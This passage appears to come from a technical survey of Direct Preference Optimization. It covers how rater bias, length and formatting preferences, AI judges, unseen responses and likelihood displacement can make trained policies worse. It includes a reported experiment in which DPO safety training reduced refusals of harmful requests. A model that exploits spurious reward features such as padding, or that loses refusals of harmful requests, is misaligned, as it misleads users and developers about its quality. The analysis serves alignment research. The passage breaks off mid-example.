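A preference label is mistaken when it differs from the rater's true judgement, meaning the choice they would make with enough time and knowledge. How much mistaken labels harm a policy depends partly on whether the errors are random or systematic. A random error is unrelated to the content of the responses, such as a click on the wrong button. A systematic error follows some feature of the responses, such as their length, whether or not that feature makes an answer better.

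### Random errors weaken a preference, systematic errors can reverse it

Suppose that true judgement favours response A over response B 80% of the time, and that slips flip one label in five. A then wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the labels. The labels still favour A, though less strongly, and will do so as long as slips flip fewer than half of them. The reward gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. With β = 0.1, DPO therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by about 1,900, compared with about a million for clean labels, so the policy almost always gives A in both cases.

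More labels also help. With ten labels on the pair, B gets the majority by chance about 6% of the time. With a hundred, this happens less than 0.01% of the time. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original preference, since (0.68 − 0.2)/(1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8. Noise-robust versions of DPO build on this kind of calculation.

Suppose raters compare a short answer and a long answer to the same question. Their true judgement would favour the short one 60% of the time, but they are in a hurry and take length as a sign of effort. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a convenient measure of this bias towards length because in the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a choice equal the gap in reward. True judgement gives the long answer log-odds of log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. If the bias adds 0.8, the total is about 0.39, and about 60% of the labels favour the long answer.

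With β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of the long answer by about 52. If the labels had matched true judgement, it would have multiplied the odds of the short answer by about 58. If the reference model gives each answer half the time, the trained policy gives the long one about 98% of the time, even though most of the raters would prefer the short one on reflection.

Extra labels make this error more likely. With ten labels, the short answer still gets a majority by chance about 17% of the time, but with a hundred, this happens only about 2% of the time. Held-out comparisons don't expose the problem, because the same raters label them with the same bias, and the held-out loss falls just as it would without that bias.

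### How quality can rise first and fall later

With only two answers, a smaller β makes the policy more likely to give whichever answer the labels favour, so the policy either improves steadily or gets steadily worse. With more answers, it can improve and then get worse, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, splits a learned reward into a true part and a spurious part:

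r(y) = α · q(y) + (1 − α) · s(y)

Here q is the real quality of a response, s is whatever else the raters reward, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( [α · q(y) + (1 − α) · s(y)] / β )

Gans states the result for reward-model RL. It also holds for DPO when there are enough comparisons to determine the reward of every response, because the two methods then have the same optimum. The coefficient β divides both the quality part of the reward and the spurious part, so lowering it to get more quality also produces more of the spurious feature.

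To see what follows, let α = 1/2 and suppose a model can answer a question in three ways. It can give a wrong answer (q = 0, s = 0), a good one (q = 1, s = 0), or a long padded one that contains a little of what the user needs (q = 0.25, s = 1.25). The learned rewards are then 0, 0.5 and 0.75. Raters pick the padded answer over the good one only 56% of the time, which is hardly a scandal. The reference model seldom writes the padded answer, and the optimal policy changes with β as follows:

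| | Wrong | Good | Padded | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.49 |
| β = 0.5 | 27% | 71% | 2% | 0.72 |
| β = 0.2 | 7% | 87% | 6% | 0.88 |
| β = 0.1 | <1% | 80% | 20% | 0.85 |
| β = 0.05 | <1% | 25% | 75% | 0.44 |

At first the policy mostly moves probability from wrong answers to good ones, and quality rises. Once the wrong answers are gone, further optimisation can only move probability from good answers to padded ones. At β = 0.05 the policy is worse than the model it started from. All three answers occur in the dataset and the number of labels is unlimited, so the drop in quality comes entirely from the raters' slight preference for padding.

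Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty when developers suspect that part of the reward is spurious. This works in the example, but the best penalty strength, β, depends on how much of the reward is spurious, which developers usually don't know.

### How strongly real labels favour length and formatting

Most public preference datasets don't record which rater supplied which label, but MultiPref does. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) uses 30,847 human judgements from it, covering 10,461 pairs of responses. Four people from a pool of 227 judged each pair. When one response had at least one and a half times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time (log-odds 0.99). Responses with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type, beat those without it at almost the same rate (log-odds 0.98). The two effects probably overlap, since long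 answers tend to have more formatting.

A pull of 0.99 is larger than the 0.8 in the example above, but some of it may reflect better answers, since longer answers are sometimes more complete and headings can make a long answer easier to read. Ferrara and colleagues therefore treat the figure as counting every win of the longer response as bias.

They also prove that the votes alone are not enough to find the right figure. Lowering every rater's bias towards length by some amount c and raising the true reward of long answers by the same c leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so the data fit both accounts equally well. If the raters have enough comparisons in common, the votes are enough to determine how much more one rater favours length than another, but not the level of bias that all the raters share.

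The two accounts imply very different optimal policies. Counting c as true reward instead of bias multiplies the optimal odds of a response with the feature, relative to the same response without it, by e^(c/β). For c = 0.99 and β = 0.1, this is about 20,000. Standard DPO has no separate term for a shared bias, so it treats the whole effect as quality. The same problem arises with any preference the raters share. If they all preferred a confident tone, or answers that agreed with the user's opinion, the labels would be equally consistent with confidence and agreement making answers better. Distinguishing bias from quality would require evidence from outside the dataset, such as fact-checks or judgements from people known to be free of the bias.

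### When raters disagree

Labels can mislead even when every rater judges carefully. Suppose two versions of a recipe differ only in a prominent warning about nuts. The warning lowers the score by 1 point for the 80% of raters who find it clutter, and raises it by 8 points for the 20% who have an allergy. It raises the average score by 0.8 points, but only about 42% of the labels favour it, because each rater has one vote and a strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. With β = 0.1, DPO would divide the odds of the version with the warning by about 31.

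Averaging people's scores may not be the right way to settle such a disagreement. Developers who pool labels adopt something close to a majority vote, perhaps without meaning to. Majority voting has its defenders and would do no harm in a choice between two shades of blue, but the finished dataset doesn't record how strongly the minority felt.

### AI judges in place of people

Many preference datasets now use a language model as the rater, which adds a second gap, between the AI judge and the people it replaces. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with human raters about 65% of the time. Human raters also disagree with one another, so not all of the remaining 35% is error. Whether the disagreements are systematic matters more for training than how often they occur.

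Preference labels from language models favour length, or something close to it. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare its ordinary answers to 805 instructions with answers it wrote when prompted to be richly detailed, relevant and logical. The specially prompted answers had a win rate of 70%, compared with the 50% expected if the two sets were equal. On five other sets of instructions, their win rate was between 59% and 73%. The same model wrote both sets of answers, so the gain came from how it wrote them rather than from a difference in what it knew.

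Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 rewards the amount of information in an answer, which usually grows with length. When they pasted an answer three times over, its win rate fell below 50%, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. This bias is harder to remove than a simple preference for length, because a reader with a simple question may not want the extra information even if all of it is relevant. In one of their examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the concise one.

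The instructions that developers give the judge also affect the trained model. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on several versions of a dataset, keeping the prompts and the number of pairs the same. When the judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, scored each response separately under a brief instruction, the trained model averaged 43.5 on five benchmarks, up from 34.0 before training. When the judge compared responses side by side with detailed guidelines and had to explain its choice, the average was 40.3, although a developer might well have expected this more careful procedure to give better labels.

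It is harder to say which labels were closer to human judgement, because three of the five benchmarks (MT-Bench, WildBench and ArenaHard) also rely on AI judges, and these three account for about four-fifths of the difference between the two averages. The simpler instruction may have produced better labels, or just labels closer to other AI judges' preferences. He and colleagues also compared the Llama judge with a specialised reward model that had scored much higher on a standard test of judging accuracy (94.3 against 84.0). Training on the reward model's labels produced a model that scored 1.4 points lower on average, so accuracy on a general test is at best a rough guide to how useful a judge's labels will be.

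### What DPO does with a known bias

To see how a bias passes into a policy, Ferrara and colleagues planted one. They took prompts and answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and added a signature to the end of each answer. The first names came from published research on discrimination, and each suggested a gender (female or male) and a race (black or white). Sixty simulated raters then voted on the pairs. On average, they were biased towards women's names by roughly 1.0 in log-odds and towards black-coded names by a similar amount. The signature had nothing to do with the quality of the answer, so any effect it had on the policy was an error.

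Before DPO, a 0.5-billion-parameter model signed with a woman's name 50% of the time and with a black-coded name 52% of the time. After DPO, those rates rose to 96% and 99%. An 8-billion-parameter model from a different family ended at 97% and 99%.

When two responses differed only in the name, the one with the black-coded name won about 67% of the votes. One group of twenty raters leaned the other way on this feature, so the votes partly cancelled. Training turned this majority into a near-certain preference, which confirms that DPO exaggerates a moderate bias in practice, as expected from the arithmetic. The simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which real people do not, and the experiment is not evidence about prejudice among real raters.

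Training with DPO on the human labels of MultiPref lengthened answers but hardly changed the share that used Markdown, even though the raters had favoured length and Markdown almost equally. The smaller model's average answer grew from 289 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 385, and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The share of answers with Markdown rose from 58% to 62% for the smaller model and from 56% to 57% for the larger, both within the variation between training runs.

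The preference for Markdown had not disappeared. Ferrara and colleagues used each model's implicit reward to predict human labels that the model had not trained on. In both models, the predictions were about 7 percentage points more accurate for pairs that differed in formatting than for pairs that did not. For length, the gap was 13 points in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. Some of each gap could arise because pairs that differ in length or formatting are also easier to judge in other ways. Still, the formatting result suggests that a policy can learn a bias that barely shows in its ordinary output.

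### Why length in particular

Length was the first side effect of DPO to attract much study. Rafailov and colleagues report that, in 2024 work by Park and colleagues, models trained with DPO wrote increasingly long answers throughout training, even after their win rate stopped improving. Biased labels are one obvious cause, but Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that the DPO loss also adds bias.

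Their argument starts from the way a language model assigns probability to a response, one token at a time. The implicit reward of a whole response is therefore a sum over its tokens:

r̂(y) = β · [sum over tokens of log(π(token)/π_ref(token))]

Suppose training raises this log-ratio by 0.01 for every token in a winning response. Before multiplication by β, the total rises by 1 for a 100-token winner and by 3 for a 300-token winner. According to Lu and colleagues, a long winner therefore gets an inflated reward and contributes more to each update than an equally good short one. They regard this weakness as specific to DPO because a reward model gives the whole response a single score.

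To test the idea, they drew two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred response was always the longer and one in which it was always the shorter. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each set, using both ordinary DPO and their own variant, SamPO. SamPO randomly samples tokens from the longer response so that the two sums in the loss have the same number of terms. Before this training, the model averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks.

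| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Winner always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

DPO collapsed when trained on the pairs with short winners, but SamPO did not, so the form of the loss clearly matters. But most of the collapse came from one instruction-following benchmark, where the score fell from 37 to 6. On these pairs, SamPO only brought the model back to where it had started. The two sets also differ in more than length, since people may prefer short answers for particular kinds of question. On the full dataset, which is the normal case, SamPO's advantage was less than one point.

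The sum is also correct in theory. It follows from DPO's derivation, and a policy that fitted the true preferences exactly would assign the right reward to responses of any length. Lu and colleagues' argument is about training before the policy reaches that fit, when the number of updates is limited and the loss falls in whatever way is easiest.

Rafailov and colleagues draw a related conclusion in their 2024 paper on direct methods, suggesting that a model with little capacity, or one kept close to the reference model, relies on the simplest feature that helps it predict the labels. They sampled responses to new prompts from trained models and, for each model, fitted a straight line that predicts log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the length of y. R², the share of the variation in this log ratio that length accounts for, was much higher in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or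 6.9 billion. At every size it was also higher in models with a small KL budget, which limits how far training can move them from the reference model.

The second finding counts against the hope that a strong KL penalty will prevent over-optimisation, but it is open to doubt. R² measures the share of variation that length explains, not the amount, so length could account for most of a very small change. Part of the relationship also follows from the definition of the KL divergence. On a policy's own responses, the log-ratio is positive on average at each step, so a longer response tends to accumulate a higher total even if the policy is not biased towards length. The difference between small and large models is harder to explain in these ways, and it fits with the finding that the smallest model over-optimised most readily.

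DPO does not make every model wordier. When Lu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on the full UltraFeedback dataset, its answers grew from 262 tokens to 372. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on the same data stayed at about 420 tokens. Lu and colleagues think its length was stable because it had already been through several rounds of preference training.

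### Correcting for length

If length were the only problem, correcting for it would be enough. The best-known correction, from Park and colleagues, is often called R-DPO. It takes the winning response's length minus the losing response's, multiplies the difference by a coefficient, and adds the result to the margin inside the DPO loss. When the winner is longer, this term supplies part of the margin, so the policy learns less from that pair.

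Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without this correction over a range of KL budgets. Both versions over-optimised. The corrected model did better once they adjusted the win rates for length. But at small KL budgets its unadjusted win rate was lower than that of standard DPO, and they say the correction may even have made over-optimisation worse. They conclude that length is only one of the features that training can exploit. GPT-4, their judge, tends to favour fuller answers, so the unadjusted win rates may understate the corrected model's quality, but this bias would not explain why that quality still rose and then fell.

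Developers also have to choose the size of the correction. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that the published coefficient of 0.02 made the policy collapse to answers of 138 tokens. This may be because a coefficient that large gives a winner with 100 extra tokens a head start of 2 points, about twice the labels' entire bias towards length. The share of answers with Markdown rose to 70%, so the policy seems to have replaced one superficial feature with another.

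With a coefficient of 0.005, R-DPO removed 77% of the extra length in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. But its implicit reward now predicted human labels less well on pairs that differed in length than on other pairs, which Ferrara and colleagues took as a sign that the correction had overshot and created a bias towards short answers. SamPO's answers were longer than ordinary DPO's, averaging 421 tokens against 385 in the smaller model and 383 against 378 in the larger. These results come from a single dataset and from researchers with a rival method, a bias-adjusted loss, but they suggest that a length correction tuned on one dataset may not suit another.

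Longer answers also make DPO's benefits harder to measure. Hu and colleagues compared models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters before and after DPO, once against a fixed set of reference answers and once against reference answers of similar length. DPO raised the win rate in both comparisons, but by less when the lengths matched, so longer answers explain only part of the apparent gain.

### How flawed data can still improve a model

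Geng and colleagues show that preference data can be useful without being very good. They used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of responses, one from a 3-billion-parameter model and the other from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The response from the larger of these two models was always labelled the winner, and no person or AI judge compared the responses. The trained model's average score across eleven benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on a well-known dataset, built with much stronger models and judged by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

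Geng and colleagues call their explanation the delta learning hypothesis. A preference pair, unlike an example to imitate, can teach a model through the difference between its two responses, even when neither is better than what the model already writes. In an earlier test on a different 8-billion-parameter model, they used only responses from weaker models. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the average score from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same responses paired with the rejected ones raised it to 64.5.

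The labels in the main experiment were crude as well. They followed the rule that the larger model's response always wins, and when GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it agreed with only about 80% of them. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, no better than training on the rule's labels. If we take GPT-4o's labels as correct, the rule had about the same error rate as the example with random slips, and its errors did no visible harm.

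This is a good reply to the claim that flawed data must produce a flawed policy, but it mainly addresses weak responses, not raters' systematic errors. Geng and colleagues also study a simple mathematical model in which a student learns from two imperfect teachers. The student improves if the better teacher's advantage outweighs whatever part of the teachers' errors reinforces the student's own mistakes. With many dimensions, and teachers whose errors are unrelated to the student's, the errors seldom line up in this way. But a taste that the raters share pushes the labels in the same direction every time, and it appears precisely in the difference between the winning and losing responses.

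In their experiments, the direction of the labels affected whether training helped. In one, training a model to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while reversing the labels lowered it from 63.9 to 63.2. Correct labels did not always help. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse when trained to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model, perhaps because training lowered the probability of both responses when both were better than its own.

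Two studies find that the gap in quality between the two responses matters, but they disagree somewhat about how much the quality of the responses themselves matters. Geng and colleagues found that better winners brought little further benefit once they were about as good as the model's own answers. He and colleagues, who selected pairs by an AI judge's scores from 0 to 9, recommend a moderate gap of 2 or 3 points and, as a separate principle, high scores for both responses.

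The most striking of the delta learning experiments is also the simplest. Geng and colleagues took a model with 3 billion parameters that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and treated the number of headings as the quality to improve. They then trained it in several ways:

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitation of answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
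| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections against 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the three sections it had seen. DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the two examples and far past both, until it made almost every word a heading. This would be a great success if more headings really were better, but a serious failure if the labels reflected only a mild preference for a third heading. DPO's training data contained no answer with more than three sections, so no comparison could have shown where to stop.

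## How unseen responses gain probability

Better raters would remove the bias towards long answers and headings, but they would add no information about responses that nobody compared. Training on a pair can change the probability of every other response to the prompt, and the probabilities must still add up to one. So if the combined probability of the two compared responses falls, the combined probability of the others rises by the same amount. From here on, we assume that every label matches the rater's true judgement, to separate this problem from mistaken labels.

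### Three responses and two labels

Take a prompt with three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a reference model that gives each of them a third of the time. Two raters compare y₁ with y₂. One honestly prefers y₁, the other honestly prefers y₂, and nobody judges y₃. Write Δ for the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂. The reference model finds the two equally likely, so Δ = β log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)), and the average DPO loss is

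−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

This is lowest at Δ = 0, where it equals log 2, or about 0.69. Every policy that makes y₁ and y₂ equally likely therefore reaches the minimum, however much probability it gives y₃. Suppose that y₁ and y₂ each have a true reward of 1 and y₃ has a true reward of 0. Three of these policies then compare as follows:

| Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | KL divergence from reference | Average true reward |
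|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 (reference) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The coefficient β doesn't distinguish between them, because here it multiplies a difference of zero. A reward model would be trained on no more information about y₃ than DPO is, and might score it wrongly. But if it gave all three responses the same score, the reference model would be the unique optimal policy in reward-model RL, because that method computes the KL penalty on the policy's own responses.

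Rafailov and colleagues (2024) illustrate a general result with the limiting case of this example, in which y₃ gets either no probability or all of it. Training can shift the log-probability of every possible response from its value under the reference model. Each comparison constrains only the difference between two of these shifts. A dataset has far fewer comparisons than there are possible responses, so the shifts can change in many ways without altering the constrained differences. For example, the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair can fall by the same amount, with the lost probability going to a response outside the dataset.

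Rafailov and colleagues state in their Proposition 1 that the loss has infinitely many minima that put weight on unseen responses if two conditions hold. First, every prompt must have at least one unseen response, which is nearly always true. Second, it must be possible to change the probabilities of seen responses without affecting any comparison in the loss. They regard the second condition as harder to meet and give contradictory labels as an example, but lowering the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same factor always meets it. Contradictory labels matter because they give the DPO loss a minimum in the first place.

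Training may not reach a bad minimum even if one exists. In this example, if training starts from the reference model, the two labels pull the policy equally in opposite directions, so it doesn't move. Rashidinejad and Tian raise a similar objection to a failure example from Huang and colleagues, which relies on changing parameters for which the data contain no samples, something gradient descent wouldn't do.

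If each response had its own parameter, the damage would also be small. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the only label ranks y₁ above y₂. Each update raises the parameter for y₁ and lowers the one for y₂ by the same amount. By the time the two are equally likely, at 42% each, y₃ has risen from 10% to 15% without any change to its own parameter. With more training, y₁ gains most of the probability and y₃ declines again. But a language model uses the same weights to produce every response, so an update meant for one pair can raise the probability of an unseen response directly.

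### One comparison in a small tree

Rafailov and colleagues built a toy version of text generation to see where the probability goes when parameters are shared. The model makes three choices in a row, with three options each time, which gives 27 possible sequences. They first trained a small recurrent neural network to imitate three of these sequences. They then trained it on one comparison, between two of the three, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with β set to 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

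All three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the comparison, mostly to a few of them. The compared sequences, including the preferred one, could lose much of their probability. The pattern was similar at every β. In one DPO run the preferred sequence kept much of its probability, but results were noisy across repeated runs, as expected if the loss has many solutions and each run reaches one of them by chance.

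The task deliberately exaggerates the shortage of data. Its sequences also have no true reward, so the experiment shows that probability can shift to sequences outside the dataset, but not that the policy gets worse when this happens.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest another route to unseen responses, based on the way a model writes one token at a time. In this reading, each partial response has a value that depends on the values of its possible continuations:

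value = β log [average of exp(value of continuation/β) under the reference model]

With a large β, this value is close to the ordinary average of the continuations' values, and with a small β it is close to the highest of them. Suppose an opening phrase has ten equally likely continuations. The model's implicit value is 0 for nine of them and, by mistake, 1 for the tenth, which no rater saw. The opening phrase then has a value of 0.16 with β = 1 and 0.77 with β = 0.1, so with a small β a single overestimate makes the text leading up to it more likely. This could explain why a policy that fits its comparisons well still writes poor answers, though Rafailov and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and didn't test it separately.

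### Unanimous labels and the fixed margin of IPO

When every label on a pair favours the same response, the DPO loss has no minimum, and minimising it pushes the other response's probability towards zero whatever the value of β. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the scale on which DPO measures preference.

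They show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, both DPO and reward-model RL maximise the average log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a rater prefers the policy's response to a comparison response. On this scale, raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 gains 0.41, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 gains 2.3. The second increase would change fewer than one choice in a hundred, yet it counts more than five times as much as the first. At p = 1 the log-odds are infinite, and no KL penalty of finite strength can offset them.

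Small samples make this problem common. Suppose 80% of raters would prefer response A to response B. Three randomly chosen raters would all pick A about 51% of the time, and ten would do so about 11% of the time. In each case, the ideal DPO policy never produces B, although a fifth of raters prefer it.

A reward model is trained towards the same infinite target, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice it never reaches it, because developers regularise reward models. The scores therefore remain finite, and the resulting policy stays closer to the reference model. They think DPO loses this accidental protection by dropping the reward model. Their argument reverses the case for escaping Goodhart's law, because it treats the reward model's poor fit as a safeguard. They acknowledge that stopping DPO early restores some of the protection.

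IPO uses the preference probability p itself instead of its log-odds. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 0.1, raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.009, and no preference can be worth more than 1. Let h be the log of the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's under the policy, minus the same log ratio under the reference model. At IPO's optimum, h equals the difference between the two responses' average probabilities of being preferred, divided by the penalty coefficient τ, so it can't exceed 1/τ.

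The training loss uses each comparison twice. With the winner listed first, the target for h is 1/τ, and with the loser listed first, it is 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives

½(h − 1/τ)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2τ))² + a constant

so training aims at a fixed margin of 1/(2τ), halfway between the two targets. With τ = 0.05, which corresponds to β = 0.1, the margin is 10.

However, a margin still constrains only the difference between two responses' log-probabilities. If a single label prefers y₁ to y₂ among the three equally likely responses from earlier, a policy with probabilities of 0.98 for y₁, 0.00004 for y₂ and 0.02 for y₃ meets the margin exactly. So does one with 0.01 for y₁, 0.0000005 for y₂ and 0.99 for y₃. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a unique minimum, but their proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a data-generating policy that can produce every response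 the reference model can. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* criticizes both IPO and DPO for controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not the probability of either, and argues that the KL term therefore fails when there are too few constraints.

### When the preferred response also becomes less likely

A direct loss can fall even when the winner becomes less probable. Suppose the winner and loser each start at 20%, and training lowers them to 10% and 1%. The winner was as likely as the loser and is now ten times as likely, so the loss is lower. But the total probability of all other responses has risen from 60% to 89%.

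Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement, which they define as a decrease in both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Earlier work had blamed the effect on limited model capacity, on long responses, on having many training examples or on the fine-tuning that precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested it in a setting that removes most of these causes. They used prompts that contain a statement and ask whether the model agrees, with one-token answers. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt. They repeated this for ten prompts and averaged the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability:

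| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of Sure; Maybe, No, Never |

When the model was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability that "Yes" lost went to the same word in lowercase or with a leading space, which is harmless. When the two answers had similar meanings, the lost probability often went to an answer with the opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues found similar effects with IPO and in models that had skipped the earlier fine-tuning.

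In their explanation, a model scores each possible next token by comparing that token's fixed-length vector with a vector that summarises the text so far. Training on a pair moves the summary vector towards the winner's vector and away from the loser's. Every other token then gains or loses probability depending on how well its vector lines up with that direction.

A one-dimensional example reproduces this surprising result. Place the words on a scale of negativity, with Yes at −1, No at 1 and Never at 2, and let a token's score be its position times the summary. To favour No over Never, training has to lower the summary, which also raises the probability of Yes. If the probabilities start at 10% for Yes, 85% for No and 5% for Never, lowering the summary by 2 changes them to 86%, 13% and 0.1%. The odds of No over Never rise from 17 to about 126, as intended, but the model's most likely answer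 is now Yes.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden embeddings, the vectors that the model computes before it writes each token. Let H₊ be the sum of these vectors over the winner and H₋ the sum over the loser. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H₊ · H₋ − H₊ · H₊

and a higher value predicts more displacement. They tested this by training models on groups of 512 pairs taken from different parts of the ranking. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the further its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups the preferred responses became more likely. A simple measure of shared wording did not predict the effect.

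In high-scoring pairs, the losing response was often longer than the winning one. This is another possible explanation for the collapse that Lu and colleagues saw when they trained with DPO on pairs in which the shorter response always won. Neither group tested the connection.

In the most worrying result, safety training made models refuse fewer harmful requests. Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Each model wrote two answers to every harmful prompt, and a judge model labeled which answers were refusals. The researchers preferred refusals to non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rate fell by similar amounts on test prompts.

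In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, much as it had with No and Never. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the labels were not the cause. The choice of pairs did matter. When Razin and colleagues used human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models, the preferred responses became more likely and the refusal rate didn't collapse.

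Rafailov and colleagues reply that, in many less dramatic cases, some decline in the probability of preferred responses is necessary for improvement. These responses resemble what the reference model already writes, so a policy that moves away from that model makes them less likely on average. A policy can hardly learn to write better answers than those in the dataset without taking some probability away from the dataset's answers. Win rates at first rose as the preferred responses became less likely, and began to drop only beyond a certain point.

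Razin and colleagues partly agree. Direct methods have improved many general-purpose assistants, which suggests to them that displacement is often benign in that setting. The reply does show that a drop in the preferred response's probability isn't in itself evidence of failure. But it concerns an average over the preferred responses and doesn't identify which responses have gained probability. In the refusal experiment, the researchers had to read the model's outputs to find that out.

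### A single unlucky comparison

Honest raters can disagree, so a single label may favour the response that most of them would reject. Rashidinejad and Tian used their Type II construction, in which a good response loses by chance, to show that a little of this noise can make a policy worse. In the opposite case, Type I, a poor response wins by chance.

The Type I construction has three responses and N comparisons. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and response 3 has a true reward of 0. Each comparison sets response 1 against response 2 with probability 1 − 1/N, and against response 3 with probability 1/N. Response 3 therefore appears once on average, and it appears exactly once with probability (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which is at least 1/e, or 37%, for all N ≥ 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it then wins with probability σ(−1) = 1/(1 + e), or 27%. So in at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or 9.9%, of such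 datasets, response 3 appears in exactly one comparison and wins it.

The policy gives each response a parameter between 0 and 1 and picks it with probability proportional to e raised to that parameter. Rashidinejad and Tian even reveal the best parameters for responses 1 and 2, which leaves only response 3 to learn. The single relevant label favours it, so DPO raises its parameter to the maximum. They work through two versions:

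| True reward of response 2 | Average reward at start | Best possible | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

In both versions, DPO ends more than 0.15 below the best available policy, whatever the value of β. The same holds for IPO. It also holds for χPO, a correction that Huang and colleagues proposed, when β is small. In the second version, the policy starts at its best and gets worse, even though its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.1 at the end. Keeping a policy close to its starting point therefore does not guarantee that it won't get worse.

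More data doesn't help here because the rare comparison becomes rarer as N grows. If its share of the dataset stayed fixed, extra labels would eventually correct the mistake. But real datasets often have one label per pair, spread over many thousands of prompts. If 10,000 prompts each had this structure and the model learned about each one separately, around 1,000 would have a misleading label. Shared parameters might average out some of these errors, an effect the construction doesn't account for.

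Rashidinejad and Tian regard their result as stronger than earlier proofs that DPO can fail. Those proofs relied on infinite rewards (as in the unanimous case), movement without samples, or events whose probability tends to zero. Their example needs only a bounded reward and an unlucky event whose probability does not tend to zero.

### A policy that cannot express the true reward

Unlimited honest labels would eliminate chance errors. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can still fail even then, if the model has too few parameters to represent the true reward through its own probabilities. The proof that DPO matches reward-model RL assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, which a real language model cannot do.

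Their example again has three responses, a₁, a₂ and a₃, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and its probabilities are

π(a₁), π(a₂), π(a₃) ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

The policy starts at θ = 0, where all three responses are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Raising θ makes a₁ more likely and a₂ less likely, and no value of θ makes both more likely than a₃.

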